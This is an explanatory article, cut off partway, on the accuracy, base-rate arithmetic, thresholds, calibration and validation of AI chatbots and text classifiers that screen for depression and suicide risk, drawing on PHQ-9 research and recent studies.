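# Screening for depression with AI chatbots and text classifiers: harms and safeguards

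## What does it mean to screen for depression with a chatbot or a classifier?

Automated depression screening uses software to judge, from a person's answers or writing, whether they may be depressed and need a proper assessment. The software may be a chatbot, which holds a conversation, or a text classifier, which sorts writing into categories such as "possibly depressed" and "probably not". Some tools are electronic versions of questionnaires that doctors have used for years. Others work from free conversation, social media posts or medical notes. Many people ask ChatGPT whether they might be depressed instead of using a specialised tool.

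*Depression*, a review for doctors in *The Lancet* by Malhi, Bell and colleagues (2026), gives the standard criteria for clinical depression: at least five symptoms, present most of the time for at least two weeks, that interfere with how the person functions. The two principal symptoms are low mood and a loss of interest or pleasure. The others include changes in sleep and appetite, fatigue, poor concentration, feelings of worthlessness, and thoughts of death or suicide. According to the World Health Organization's overview page, also titled *Depression*, about 280 million people had the condition in 2019, including 5% of all adults.

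Diagnosing depression takes a clinician and some time. Malhi and colleagues point out that patients seldom mention sadness first. They complain of pain, tiredness or bad sleep, and the doctor has to suspect depression and ask about it. The doctor may order tests for anaemia or an underactive thyroid, talk to the family, and wait days or weeks to see whether a crisis passes.

In *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021) describe screening as giving a questionnaire with a preset cut-off to people whom nobody has yet identified as possibly depressed, and then assessing those who screen positive. The assessment is easy to forget when software does the screening. A positive screen is a reason to assess someone, and Malhi and colleagues warn that using screening tools alone both misses serious illness and overdiagnoses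 depression. Health authorities also disagree about whether screening is worth doing. When Negeri and colleagues wrote, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended it, while the equivalent Canadian and British bodies did not.

### The PHQ-9

One questionnaire dominates this field, either as the test that the software delivers or as the yardstick for judging it. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, presented nine items, one for each diagnostic symptom of depression. People rate how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks:

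1. little interest or pleasure in things
2. low mood or hopelessness
3. sleeping badly or too much
4. tiredness
5. poor appetite or overeating
6. feeling like a failure
7. trouble concentrating
8. being noticeably slowed down, or unusually restless
9. thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself

Each answer is scored 0 (not at all), 1 (several days), 2 (more than half the days) or 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. A total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen. Kroenke and colleagues chose these round numbers partly because clinicians would find them easy to remember.

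The form can also be scored by counting symptoms, which is closer to the diagnostic criteria. This method requires at least five symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest, except that item 9 counts if the person reports it at all. The two methods can disagree. Someone who reports item 9 on several days and four other symptoms, including low mood, on more than half the days meets the symptom count for major depression but screens negative because the total is 9, below the cutoff of 10. Someone who reports two problems on more than half the days, six on several days and item 9 not at all has a total of 10 and screens positive, even though only two symptoms count.

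Neither method produces a diagnosis. Kroenke and colleagues expect a clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a past manic episode before diagnosing depression, and none of the PHQ-9's nine questions covers these.

### Four possible outcomes

To find out how often a screener errs, researchers compare it with a reference interview, a structured or semi-structured diagnostic conversation. Kroenke and colleagues had mental health professionals telephone 580 primary care patients within 48 hours of the questionnaire, without knowing their scores. The interviewers found major depression in 41 of them. At a cut-off of 10, the paper's breakdown of scores gives these counts:

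| | Major depression | No major depression |
|---|---|---|
| **Score of 10 or more** | 36 true positives | 67 false positives |
| **Score below 10** | 5 false negatives | 472 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the screener flags, here 36 of 41, or 88%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it doesn't flag, here 472 of 539, also 88%. Each is calculated from a single column of the table, and developers like to advertise both.

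The rows of the table show how likely a person's result is to be correct. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have major depression, is 36 of 103, or 35%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged people who don't have it, is 472 of 477, or 99%. The test correctly classified 88% of people with major depression and 88% of people without it, but it was wrong about nearly two of every three people it flagged, mainly because only 7% of these patients had major depression. Both predictive values change with how common the condition is.

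"False positive" is a slightly harsh label, though. The interviewers judged that 34 of the 67 had a milder depressive disorder, and those people may well have been glad that someone asked.

The choice of interview also affects measured accuracy. Negeri and colleagues pooled data from 100 studies and 44,503 people. At the usual cut-off, the PHQ-9 had a sensitivity of 85% in studies that compared it with semi-structured interviews, which trained clinicians conduct using their own judgement. In studies that used fully structured interviews, which lay people can read from a script, sensitivity was 64%. Specificity was similar, at 85% and 88%. Any accuracy figure for a chatbot therefore depends on what the chatbot was compared with.

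### From a message to a result

If a person writes, "I've hardly slept for weeks and nothing feels worth doing," what happens next depends on the software that receives it.

The simplest design is a chatbot that delivers a fixed questionnaire. HopeBot, a research system, does this with the PHQ-9 in conversation. The chatbot presents the sleep item, and the person either taps one of the four answers or types the sentence above. A tapped answer needs no interpretation, but the software has to turn a typed "for weeks" into a number, probably a 3 for sleep. The second half of the sentence gives no frequency, so a carefully designed chatbot asks how often. After nine answers, the program adds the points and compares the total with 10. Anyone can check the sum afterwards and see the answer to item 9 separately.

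The user may see the result, and in a health service the staff see it too. *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* (Kabrel, Stade and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-referral chatbot on a therapy service's website. The chatbot gathers symptoms in free text along with standard questionnaires, and clinicians receive the information before they assess the patient. In a study by Rollwage and colleagues, the tool cut assessment time, waiting times and dropout. Kabrel and colleagues want a GP or care coordinator to receive any flagged report and keep full responsibility for the decision that follows, which is what a "human in the loop" usually means.

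Other chatbots infer symptoms without presenting the questions. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, tested this on Ash, a commercial mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where all of them work and hold equity. Here the sentence about sleep is one message in a conversation of up to 300, including the chatbot's replies, from the user's first week. A large language model processes the whole conversation. The researchers replaced the model's final stage, which normally produces text, with one that outputs a single number, the estimated PHQ-9 total. They trained it on 3,111 users who had filled in the questionnaire before their first chat, and on another 2,413 whose scores AI models had estimated.

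On 422 further users, the estimate differed from the questionnaire score by about four points on average. At the cut-off of 10, sensitivity was 92% and specificity 64%. The study included no reference interview, so these figures only measure agreement with the users' own questionnaire answers. The model's positive predictive value was 91%, but a program that flagged everybody would have reached about 80%, because about 80% of the test users scored 10 or more. The model's estimates also tended towards the middle of the scale, and it placed only 40% of the severely depressed users in the severe band.

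The researchers in the study worked from past conversations and saw the estimate, while the person who wrote the sentence saw only the chatbot's ordinary reply. Tieleman and colleagues suggest that a rising estimate could one day prompt a human review, but they want more validation before anyone deploys such alerts.

A classifier can also work on existing text, such as a message to a friend or a public post. Early classifiers counted features that researchers had picked by hand, such as first-person pronouns and absolute words like "nothing". Newer ones use language models to convert the text into numbers and learn which patterns go with high questionnaire scores. Both kinds produce a score or a label for whoever runs the classifier, which may be a research group, a platform or a health service. The writer may never learn that this score or label exists. Inferring depression from text that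 a person wrote for another purpose is called passive screening. Strictly speaking, the Ash model also does this.

Everyday text seems to be a fairly weak indicator of depression. Tieleman and colleagues review studies of Facebook posts and text messages in which estimated and self-reported scores correlated at between 0.29 and 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their own model reached 0.67 on conversations in which people talk about their mood at length. Clinical notes do better than posts, at 0.61 in a study of 48,594 patients, but they exist only for patients who have already seen a clinician. Text is only one possible input. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care* (Cruz-Gonzalez, He and colleagues, 2025) reviews 85 studies, including some of models that use brain scans, blood markers and health records.

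Finally, the person may paste the sentence into a general-purpose chatbot and add, "Am I depressed?" The chatbot has no fixed set of questions and no cut-off score. It may list the symptoms of depression, offer comfort, run through something like the PHQ-9 or suggest a doctor. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care doctors, cautions that the answer can change with the wording of the question. This is hardly a screening test by a strict definition, but people use it as one. A poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 7% of American adults had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to seek professional mental health care.

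Usually only the user sees the answer. Kabrel and colleagues stress that these chatbots operate without clinician oversight and outside any care pathway. The companies do some monitoring, but it isn't clinical follow-up. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

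### Depression, suicidal thoughts and later self-harm

Screening can have three separate targets: whether someone has depression now, whether they have suicidal thoughts now, and whether they will harm themselves later. People often talk about "detecting depression" and "detecting suicide risk" as if one tool did both.

The first two overlap, because suicidal thoughts are a symptom of depression. But a person can have five other symptoms and no suicidal thoughts. The reverse case is more worrying. Someone who answers "nearly every day" to item 9 and "not at all" to everything else has a PHQ-9 total of 3, in the lowest band. Software that passes on only the total would report minimal depression and omit the answer about suicidal thoughts.

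This problem affects tools that estimate a total score from conversation. In the Ash sample, 60.6% of users scored above zero on item 9, the suicide item, but the model's single number can't be used to identify them. Much of the earlier research used the PHQ-8, a version of the questionnaire that omits this item, so good results on those data don't show whether a system detects suicidal thoughts.

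Even item 9 is only a starting point, because it combines a passive wish to be dead and thoughts of hurting oneself in one question, and a clinician has to separate them. Malhi and colleagues advise asking how often the thoughts come, how long they last and what they contain, and then asking about conviction, intent and plans. The best-known structured tool for this is the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale.

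An interview on the day can't confirm a prediction of later self-harm, so researchers have to wait and see what happens. The primary care guide describes a model that used messages patients had sent to their clinics to predict suicide-related events over the next 30 days, and it did so about as well as common assessment tools. The guide also cites a study of more than 120,000 adult patient encounters in which detection worked best when clinics combined face-to-face screening on the Columbia scale with a model based on health records, which suggests that the two methods identify partly different people. Even so, the guide describes the practical value of such predictions as uncertain.

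### How many people ask, and why

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for their mental health vary widely, largely because the surveys cover different people and measure different things. In the KFF poll, from early 2026, 16% of US adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, as had 28% of those aged 18 to 29. In a survey from the week before, one in ten adults said they use chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Surveys restricted to people who already use generative AI give higher figures. Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that nearly a third of such adults, and almost half of those in severe distress, use it for this purpose.

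The numbers for young people are harder to reconcile. *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (KPRC Click2Houston, 2026) reports on a *JAMA Pediatrics* study, which estimated that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or 8.2 million people, sought mental health advice from chatbots in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of them had told no one. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reports that in a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of those also had help from friends, family or services. The studies differ in country, age range and wording, and "advice" is a broader term than "support". The findings about telling no one and having other help may both be true, since a young person can get help from a parent without mentioning the chatbot.

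In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, about 1.2 million people, have conversations that contain explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* notes that OpenAI called its figures rough. The figures are based on what people typed, so they leave out anyone who kept such thoughts to themselves. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then and has more than a billion now, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

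Part of the appeal is convenience. In the KFF poll, 65% of people who had used AI for any kind of health advice said a major reason was wanting a quick answer. But among users under 30, 38% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, and 29% said they couldn't afford one. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have used AI for mental health advice (30% versus 14%).

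Mental health care is scarce, and much more so outside rich countries. WHO estimates that more than 75% of people with mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries receive no treatment. Kabrel and colleagues cite waits for psychotherapy of up to three months in the United States and four to five months in Germany. They also cite research showing that GPs lack the time for even short routine screenings. Software can ask the screening questions at very little cost, but it doesn't add people who can assess and treat those it flags. Kabrel and colleagues acknowledge that without more staff to review the flags, the bottleneck moves from clinicians to care coordinators.

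## How many people does a screener of a given accuracy miss or wrongly flag?

Suppose 10,000 people use a depression-screening chatbot that is as accurate as the PHQ-9 was in the pooled studies, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 85%. If 10% of them have major depression, about the same share as in those studies, then 1,000 users have it and 9,000 don't. The chatbot flags 850 of the 1,000 and misses the other 150. It also wrongly flags 1,350 of the 9,000, or 15%.

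Of the 2,200 people who get a positive result, only 850, about 39%, are depressed. The chatbot misclassifies the same share of depressed and non-depressed people, but there are nine times as many non-depressed people, so false alarms outnumber misses nine to one.

The results change with the users, even if the software stays the same:

| Users with depression | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right | Negatives that are right |
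|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 425 | 75 | 1,425 | 23% | 99% |
| 10% | 850 | 150 | 1,350 | 39% | 98% |
| 30% | 2,550 | 450 | 1,050 | 71% | 93% |

The first row shows roughly what to expect from screening the general adult population. The last row is closer to what to expect at a service that people visit because they already feel low.

The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Negeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 89% for sensitivity, so at 10% prevalence the chatbot could miss between 110 and 210 people. Specificity rose to 89% when they counted only people without an existing diagnosis or treatment, who are the people screening is for. That would cut false alarms from 1,350 to 990. And a chatbot may not match the paper form's accuracy. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (2025), an analysis of a German trial, uses the same 85% figures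 but describes the evidence that the digital PHQ-9 performs comparably as preliminary.

### Why 98% flatters the tool

Of the 7,800 people with a negative result, 7,650 don't have depression, so 98% of negatives are right. That figure is high largely because 90% of these users weren't depressed to begin with. A program that told all 10,000 people they were fine would be right 90% of the time and would miss every depressed user. If a screener had the same specificity but caught only half the depressed users, about 94% of its negatives would still be right.

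A negative result lowers a user's chance of having depression from 10% to just under 2%. But the 98% figure is a poor guide to how many depressed people the tool misses. The tool misses 15% of them in every row of the table, while that figure rises as depression gets rarer.

Positive results can look too good for a similar reason. Utsa (2026), in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, trained a classifier to tell posts in Reddit's anxiety forums from posts in general-interest forums. In the test, 93% of the posts it flagged came from anxiety forums, and Utsa calls the approach suitable for large-scale screening. However, about half the test posts came from anxiety forums. With the same sensitivity (86%) and specificity (94%), only 61% of flags would be correct if one post in ten came from an anxiety forum, and 42% if one in twenty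 did. A correct flag also means only that the post came from an anxiety forum, since nobody interviewed the writers. The same arithmetic applies to depression screening.

### Moving the cut-off

The 85% figures apply to a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10. A service can choose a different one, and Negeri and colleagues report accuracy for every cut-off from 5 to 15. For 10,000 users, of whom 10% are depressed, some of their figures work out as follows:

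| Cut-off | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 980 | 20 | 4,230 | 19% |
| 8 | 920 | 80 | 2,340 | 28% |
| 10 | 850 | 150 | 1,350 | 39% |
| 12 | 750 | 250 | 900 | 45% |
| 15 | 520 | 480 | 360 | 59% |

Lowering the cut-off from 10 to 8 finds 70 more depressed people but also produces 990 more false alarms, about 14 for each extra person found. Raising it from 10 to 12 avoids 450 false alarms but misses 100 more depressed people. Choosing a cut-off for a text classifier that outputs a score involves the same trade-off.

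Researchers often pick the cut-off that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity. For the PHQ-9, this is 10 when the comparison is a semi-structured interview. Negeri and colleagues used this method to have a reference point, but they see no clinical reason to prefer it.

When researchers choose the cut-off that works best in a small sample and then measure accuracy on the same people, a tool looks better than it is. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) drew thousands of random samples from the pooled PHQ-9 data and found that this exaggerated sensitivity, especially in smaller samples. They also describe an earlier experiment with a questionnaire for postnatal depression, in which the "best" cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 across samples of 100 people and sensitivity was 7 percentage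 points too high on average. Small samples are normal in this field. In a review they cite, the median study of a depression screening tool had 194 participants, of whom only about 20 were depressed.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A more sensible approach starts with the harm each kind of error does. Many classifiers estimate the probability p that a person is depressed. Let C_FP be the harm from a false positive and C_FN the harm from a false negative, in any common unit, and assume for now that correct results do no harm.

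If the software flags the person, the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it doesn't flag them, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose a clinic decides that missing a depressed person is as bad as nine unnecessary assessments. Then C_FP is 1, C_FN is 9, and the threshold for flagging someone is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the model gives each of 100 people a 15% probability of depression, flagging them all causes 85 unnecessary assessments, for a total harm of 85. Flagging none of them misses 15 depressed people, for a total harm of 15 × 9 = 135, so the clinic should flag them. For 100 people at 5%, the total harm is 95 if the clinic flags them and 45 if it doesn't, so it should not flag them.

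When 10% of people are depressed, choosing the cut-off with the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity amounts to treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, because there are nine people without depression for every one with it. The ratio is 19 at 5% prevalence and a little over 2 at 30%. Anyone who chooses a cut-off this way is making a value judgement about how bad misses are relative to false alarms, probably without noticing.

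*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly fuller version of the rule, because finding a disease doesn't remove all of its harm. It replaces C_FN with the benefit of finding a case, which is the harm of missing it minus the harm that remains after finding it. In the paper's ovarian cancer example, the harm is 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one and 5 for a false alarm. The benefit is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

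In depression screening, a low threshold for flagging people makes sense when a flag leads to good treatment, because the benefit is large. If nobody follows up, the benefit is zero, so the threshold rises to 100% and the software shouldn't flag anyone.

The right threshold also depends on what the flag triggers. A mistaken suggestion to see a doctor does little harm, but an unneeded call to the emergency services can do a lot. Wynants and colleagues add that false positives do more harm when waiting lists are long, because they delay care for people who need it. They also acknowledge that reliable cost figures are rare. They suggest asking how many false positives one would accept to find one real case, and reporting a model's performance at several thresholds. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* sets out the general theory of this problem in machine learning.

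### Calibration

The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. For example, among people to whom the model gives a 15% chance of depression, about 15 in 100 should have it.

Many studies of classifiers report a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without depression, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks people. A model that gave everyone half their true probability of depression would have the same AUC as one that gave the true probabilities, but with a 10% threshold it would flag nobody whose true probability was between 10% and 20%.

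Language models seem prone to this kind of error. In *ADAPTS* (2026), models' ratings of recorded clinical interviews largely matched experts' ranking of who was more severely ill, but the scores themselves were consistently off. Adding clinicians' scoring conventions to the prompt helped. In *HiPAD* (2026), a fine-tuned language model identified who was depressed better than a smaller model did, but its severity scores were so extreme that it was worse at sorting people into three levels. The usual remedy is recalibration, fitting a curve that converts raw scores into the frequencies seen in people whose condition is known.

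An average calibration figure can hide errors where they matter most. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) reports that predicted probabilities differed from actual frequencies by 4% on average. They matched almost perfectly at high probabilities, but the model underestimated the risk at some lower ones. For a clinic that flags patients at a predicted risk of 10%, accuracy at low probabilities matters far more.

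A classifier calibrated at one prevalence will also be miscalibrated at another. Utsa reports an average calibration error of about 3% for the anxiety classifier, on data in which about half the posts were anxious. If only one post in ten were anxious and nothing else changed, only half of the posts the model rated at 90% would be anxious, and only a tenth of those it rated at 50%.

Two well-calibrated models can still disagree about the same person, because calibration is a property of groups. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, built 880 raters by combining 11 open models with different prompts and scoring methods, and applied them to 189 interviews. On average, two raters that each had an AUC of at least 0.70 made different flagging decisions for 40% of the participants. Calibration made the choice of rater matter much less, but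 it didn't ensure that raters agreed about individuals.

### Giving no result

Screening software can return "no result" when its confidence is low, which usually raises accuracy on the remaining cases. *DepressLLM* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.789 on all samples and 0.904 on those where the model's confidence was above 0.95.

The PHQ-9 figures show what this might look like for the 10,000 users. Suppose the chatbot gives a negative result for scores below 8, a positive result at 12 or above, and no result in between. It would then wrongly clear 80 depressed people instead of 150, and wrongly flag 900 people instead of 1,350. But 1,610 people would get no result, and 170 of them would be depressed. That is 10.6%, almost the same as before the test, so a score in this range barely changes the estimated chance that someone is depressed.

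People who get "no result" need another step, such as more questions or a talk with a clinician. If the conversation ends there, 250 depressed people go unflagged, more than the 150 missed with a single cut-off at 10.

A claim of high accuracy on confident cases therefore needs to include the number of people left out, because that number can be very large. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), which studies a different medical problem, set its method to include the correct answer about 90% of the time. The method came close to that target, but it gave both possible answers for 72.7% of cases. It also matters whether the software leaves out the right cases. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) compares several ways of choosing which cases to leave out with choosing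 them at random, and its data include essays and social media posts used to detect depression.

### Predicting suicide and self-harm

The base-rate problem is much worse for rare events. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of models that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%, depending on the outcome and study design.

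The 82% comes from case-control studies, in which researchers choose a group of people who harmed themselves and a comparison group who didn't. This design tends to exaggerate accuracy. In cohort studies, which use the records of a whole group of patients, sensitivity was 45% or 46%. More than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide had been classified as low risk.

To see what such models would do in different populations, Spittal and colleagues use the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). It measures how much more often a model flags people who will have the outcome than people who won't. The pooled models scored between 6.5 and 9.9. For comparison, the PHQ-9 scores 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, for current depression. By this measure the suicide models are actually the stronger tests, yet most of their flags are wrong because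 the outcomes are so rare. With a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the models achieved, the figures are:

| Outcome within one year | How common it is | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
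| Self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Of a million people in the general public, about 100 would die by suicide in a year. A model with a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95% would flag 45 of them, along with about 50,000 other people.

The bottom rows look better, but Spittal and colleagues point out that clinicians usually need to know about the next few days or weeks, and fewer events happen in a shorter period. They conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. They recommend instead assessing the needs of every patient treated in hospital for self-harm.

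These accuracy figures don't carry over to a chatbot meant to detect suicidal thoughts during a conversation. The models in the review predict later events, mostly from health records, insurance claims and national registries. Spittal and colleagues excluded studies that looked only at suicidal ideation or relied on self-reported outcomes. Detecting suicidal thoughts could be easier or harder than predicting later events, but at a given accuracy, a larger share of flags will still be wrong when fewer users have such thoughts.

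Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They reviewed 167 models, including ones built with traditional statistics, and found five that ranked people by risk well and were adequately calibrated when researchers tested them on new data. One of these, OxMIS, predicts suicide within a year among people with severe mental illness. The other four, the Simon models, predict suicide attempts and deaths in the 90 days after a medical visit. Seyedsalehi and colleagues argue that the evidence doesn't support blanket criticism of prediction models, because services with limited resources have to judge risk somehow and the alternative is a clinician's subjective impression.

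However, only 14 of the 167 models in the review had been tested on new data, and all the studies that developed models had a high risk of bias. Even the Simon models for suicide deaths overestimated the risk two- to fourfold in the highest-risk group.

The two reviews disagree more about how to use the numbers than about the numbers themselves. Seyedsalehi and colleagues judge a model by whether it ranks people well and gives realistic probabilities, while Spittal and colleagues judge it by how many of its flags are right. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Spittal and colleagues list one of the Simon models with a sensitivity of 48%, a specificity of 96% and a positive predictive value of 0.3%, which means about one flag in 330 was followed by a suicide.

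By the threshold rule, acting on those flags makes sense only if finding one such person does more than about 330 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. A friendly phone call might meet that standard if such calls prevent enough deaths. A stay in a psychiatric hospital would be much harder to justify, because it does far more harm when it is unnecessary.

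## How accurate are these systems against a clinical interview, and whom do they miss?

Most published accuracy figures for depression chatbots and classifiers don't come from a comparison with a clinical interview. Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) note in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* that much of the research relies instead on people's own statements about their diagnosis or on their behaviour online. An accuracy figure measures how often a system's output matches a label, so interpreting it requires knowing where the label came from.

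### Where the labels come from

The cheapest way to label people as depressed or healthy is to collect social media accounts whose owners say they have depression and treat everyone else as healthy. Moon and colleagues warn that both steps introduce errors, because a post that mentions depression doesn't establish a diagnosis and some people who never mention it are depressed. These labels also suit screening poorly, because people who report a diagnosis have usually already received it from a doctor, while screening is meant to find people who haven't been identified yet.

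A questionnaire score is better, since it at least covers the symptoms. A reference interview is better still because the interviewer can ask what a person meant, find out whether the symptoms disrupt daily life, and consider whether grief or a physical illness explains them.

Agreement with a questionnaire is weaker evidence because the questionnaire itself makes mistakes. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 10,000 users are depressed. If the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, a chatbot that reproduced every PHQ-9 result would still miss 150 of them. A classifier might instead agree with the PHQ-9 90% of the time, both for people who screen positive and for people who screen negative. If its errors are unrelated to the questionnaire's, it would flag 780 of the 1,000 depressed users and 1,980 of the other 9,000. Its sensitivity and specificity against the interview would both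 be 78%, and only 28% of its flags would be correct.

Some people also fill in questionnaires carelessly. Tieleman and colleagues had an AI model compare 750 users' conversations on Ash, a mental health chatbot, with their PHQ-9 answers. The model found passages that contradicted the overall score in 10% of cases, and in a third of the cases where the score indicated minimal symptoms. About 7% of users gave the same answer to all nine questions. A classifier that disagrees with such a score may be right, but confirming this requires an interview.

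### HopeBot and the paper form

There is good evidence that scores from HopeBot, a research chatbot that delivers the PHQ-9 in conversation, agree with those from the ordinary questionnaire, but none yet that it identifies depression accurately against a diagnosis. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested it on 132 adults in the UK and China in *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*. Each person filled in the ordinary PHQ-9 alone and then, in the same session, answered its nine questions in a chat of about 25 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4o interpreted the replies, and separate code added up the points, so the model couldn't get the sum wrong.

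HopeBot and the form gave identical totals for 59 people (45%), and the median difference was one point. The intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.92. Although HopeBot's scores were not systematically higher or lower than the form's, the two scores put 37 people (28%) in neighbouring severity bands. About 95% of the paired totals were within roughly four points of each other, but four points can move someone from 8 to 12, past the usual cut-off.

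Participants had answered the same questions minutes earlier, so memory may account for some of the agreement. Guo and colleagues excluded 59 of the 191 people who enrolled for leaving too much of the survey unfinished or giving vague, incoherent or AI-written answers. A person who is exhausted and can't concentrate might well leave a survey unfinished. Nearly nine in ten of those who remained had a degree.

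Of the 75 participants who compared their two results, 53 trusted HopeBot's more, and many of them liked its explanations. Nothing in the study suggests that its scores were more accurate, and Guo and colleagues say they tested whether two formats agree. Testing diagnostic accuracy would require comparing the scores with a clinician's assessment.

### When the transcript contains the answers

Some studies compare language models with interviews and report nearly perfect results. Often, though, the model was given a transcript of the person answering the same questions that produced their depression score. Psychologists call this criterion contamination, meaning that the information used to make a prediction overlaps with the information that defines the right answer.

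Suppose an interviewer asks, "Have you had trouble sleeping?", the person says yes, and the interviewer records a sleep symptom. A model that reads the transcript and records the same symptom has interpreted "yes" correctly, but this isn't evidence that it could detect poor sleep in someone who hadn't been asked about it.

Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, measured how much a language model's estimate of depression depends on the interview it is given. They recruited 110 people at a university and interviewed each of them twice in one sitting. The first interview was a life history, with broad questions about work, relationships, health and coping. The second consisted of ten yes-or-no questions based on the diagnostic criteria for depression, and the number of symptoms reported became the person's score.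 Three language models then estimated this score from each interview separately. Li and colleagues call the structured interview the "mirror" condition because its text closely matches the test that produced the score.

GPT-4 Turbo's results were typical:

| | From the structured interview | From the life history |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlation with the interview score** | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| **Share of actual symptoms it found** | 88% | 40% |
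| **Share of the symptoms it listed that were right** | 90% | 37% |
| **Correlation with the person's PHQ-9 score** | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The bottom row is the most important. If the 0.90 reflected a better measurement of depression, the same estimates should also have matched a separate measure of depression better, but they didn't. Li and colleagues conclude that mirror studies test reliability, meaning whether a model can serve as a second rater of an interview. A clinic might use such a model to check its staff's scoring, but a service that has already asked about every symptom has little need for software to infer them.

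The life-history result is better than it looks beside the 0.90. The PHQ-9 correlated with the interview score at 0.58, so a model working from talk about jobs and friends ranked people by severity about as well as the standard questionnaire did. It was much worse at identifying which symptoms they had. The life history also included questions about sleep, eating and mental health, which helped the models somewhat, although leaving out the sleep or appetite symptom barely changed the correlations. The score was a symptom count from a brief interview, not a clinical diagnosis, and the university sample was fairly small.

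### Estimating severity from conversations with an AI

Conversations on Ash are mostly free of this problem because users talk about whatever they like. Tieleman and colleagues report an AUC of 0.88 for their model at the PHQ-9 cut-off of 10.

The model underestimated the symptoms of many severely depressed users, but it put only two of the 127 in the test set below the cut-off, in the minimal or mild bands. It correctly placed just one of the 29 users with minimal symptoms. Most of the training examples came from people with high scores, so the model tends to estimate at least moderate symptoms for nearly everyone. This matters less on Ash, where most users scored 10 or more, than it would where fewer people score that high. If only 10% of users did, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 22% of the users it flagged would actually score 10 or more.

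An older study, which Tieleman and colleagues cite, had the opposite balance. Shin and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 on diary entries from 91 users of a mental health app and found a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 95%. Like the Ash study, theirs used the PHQ-9 as the label.

The Ash figures also leave out anyone who skipped the questionnaire or exchanged fewer than ten messages with the chatbot. These people may differ systematically from those who were included. Tieleman and colleagues cite research on other digital health studies in which people who were more depressed at the start tended to drop out earlier.

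### 555 interviews and a misleading 86%

Zhu and colleagues provide a much stricter test. They used interviews with 555 adults, whom master's-level clinicians separately assessed with the SCID, a standard diagnostic interview. The clinicians found major depression in 81 of the adults (14.6%).

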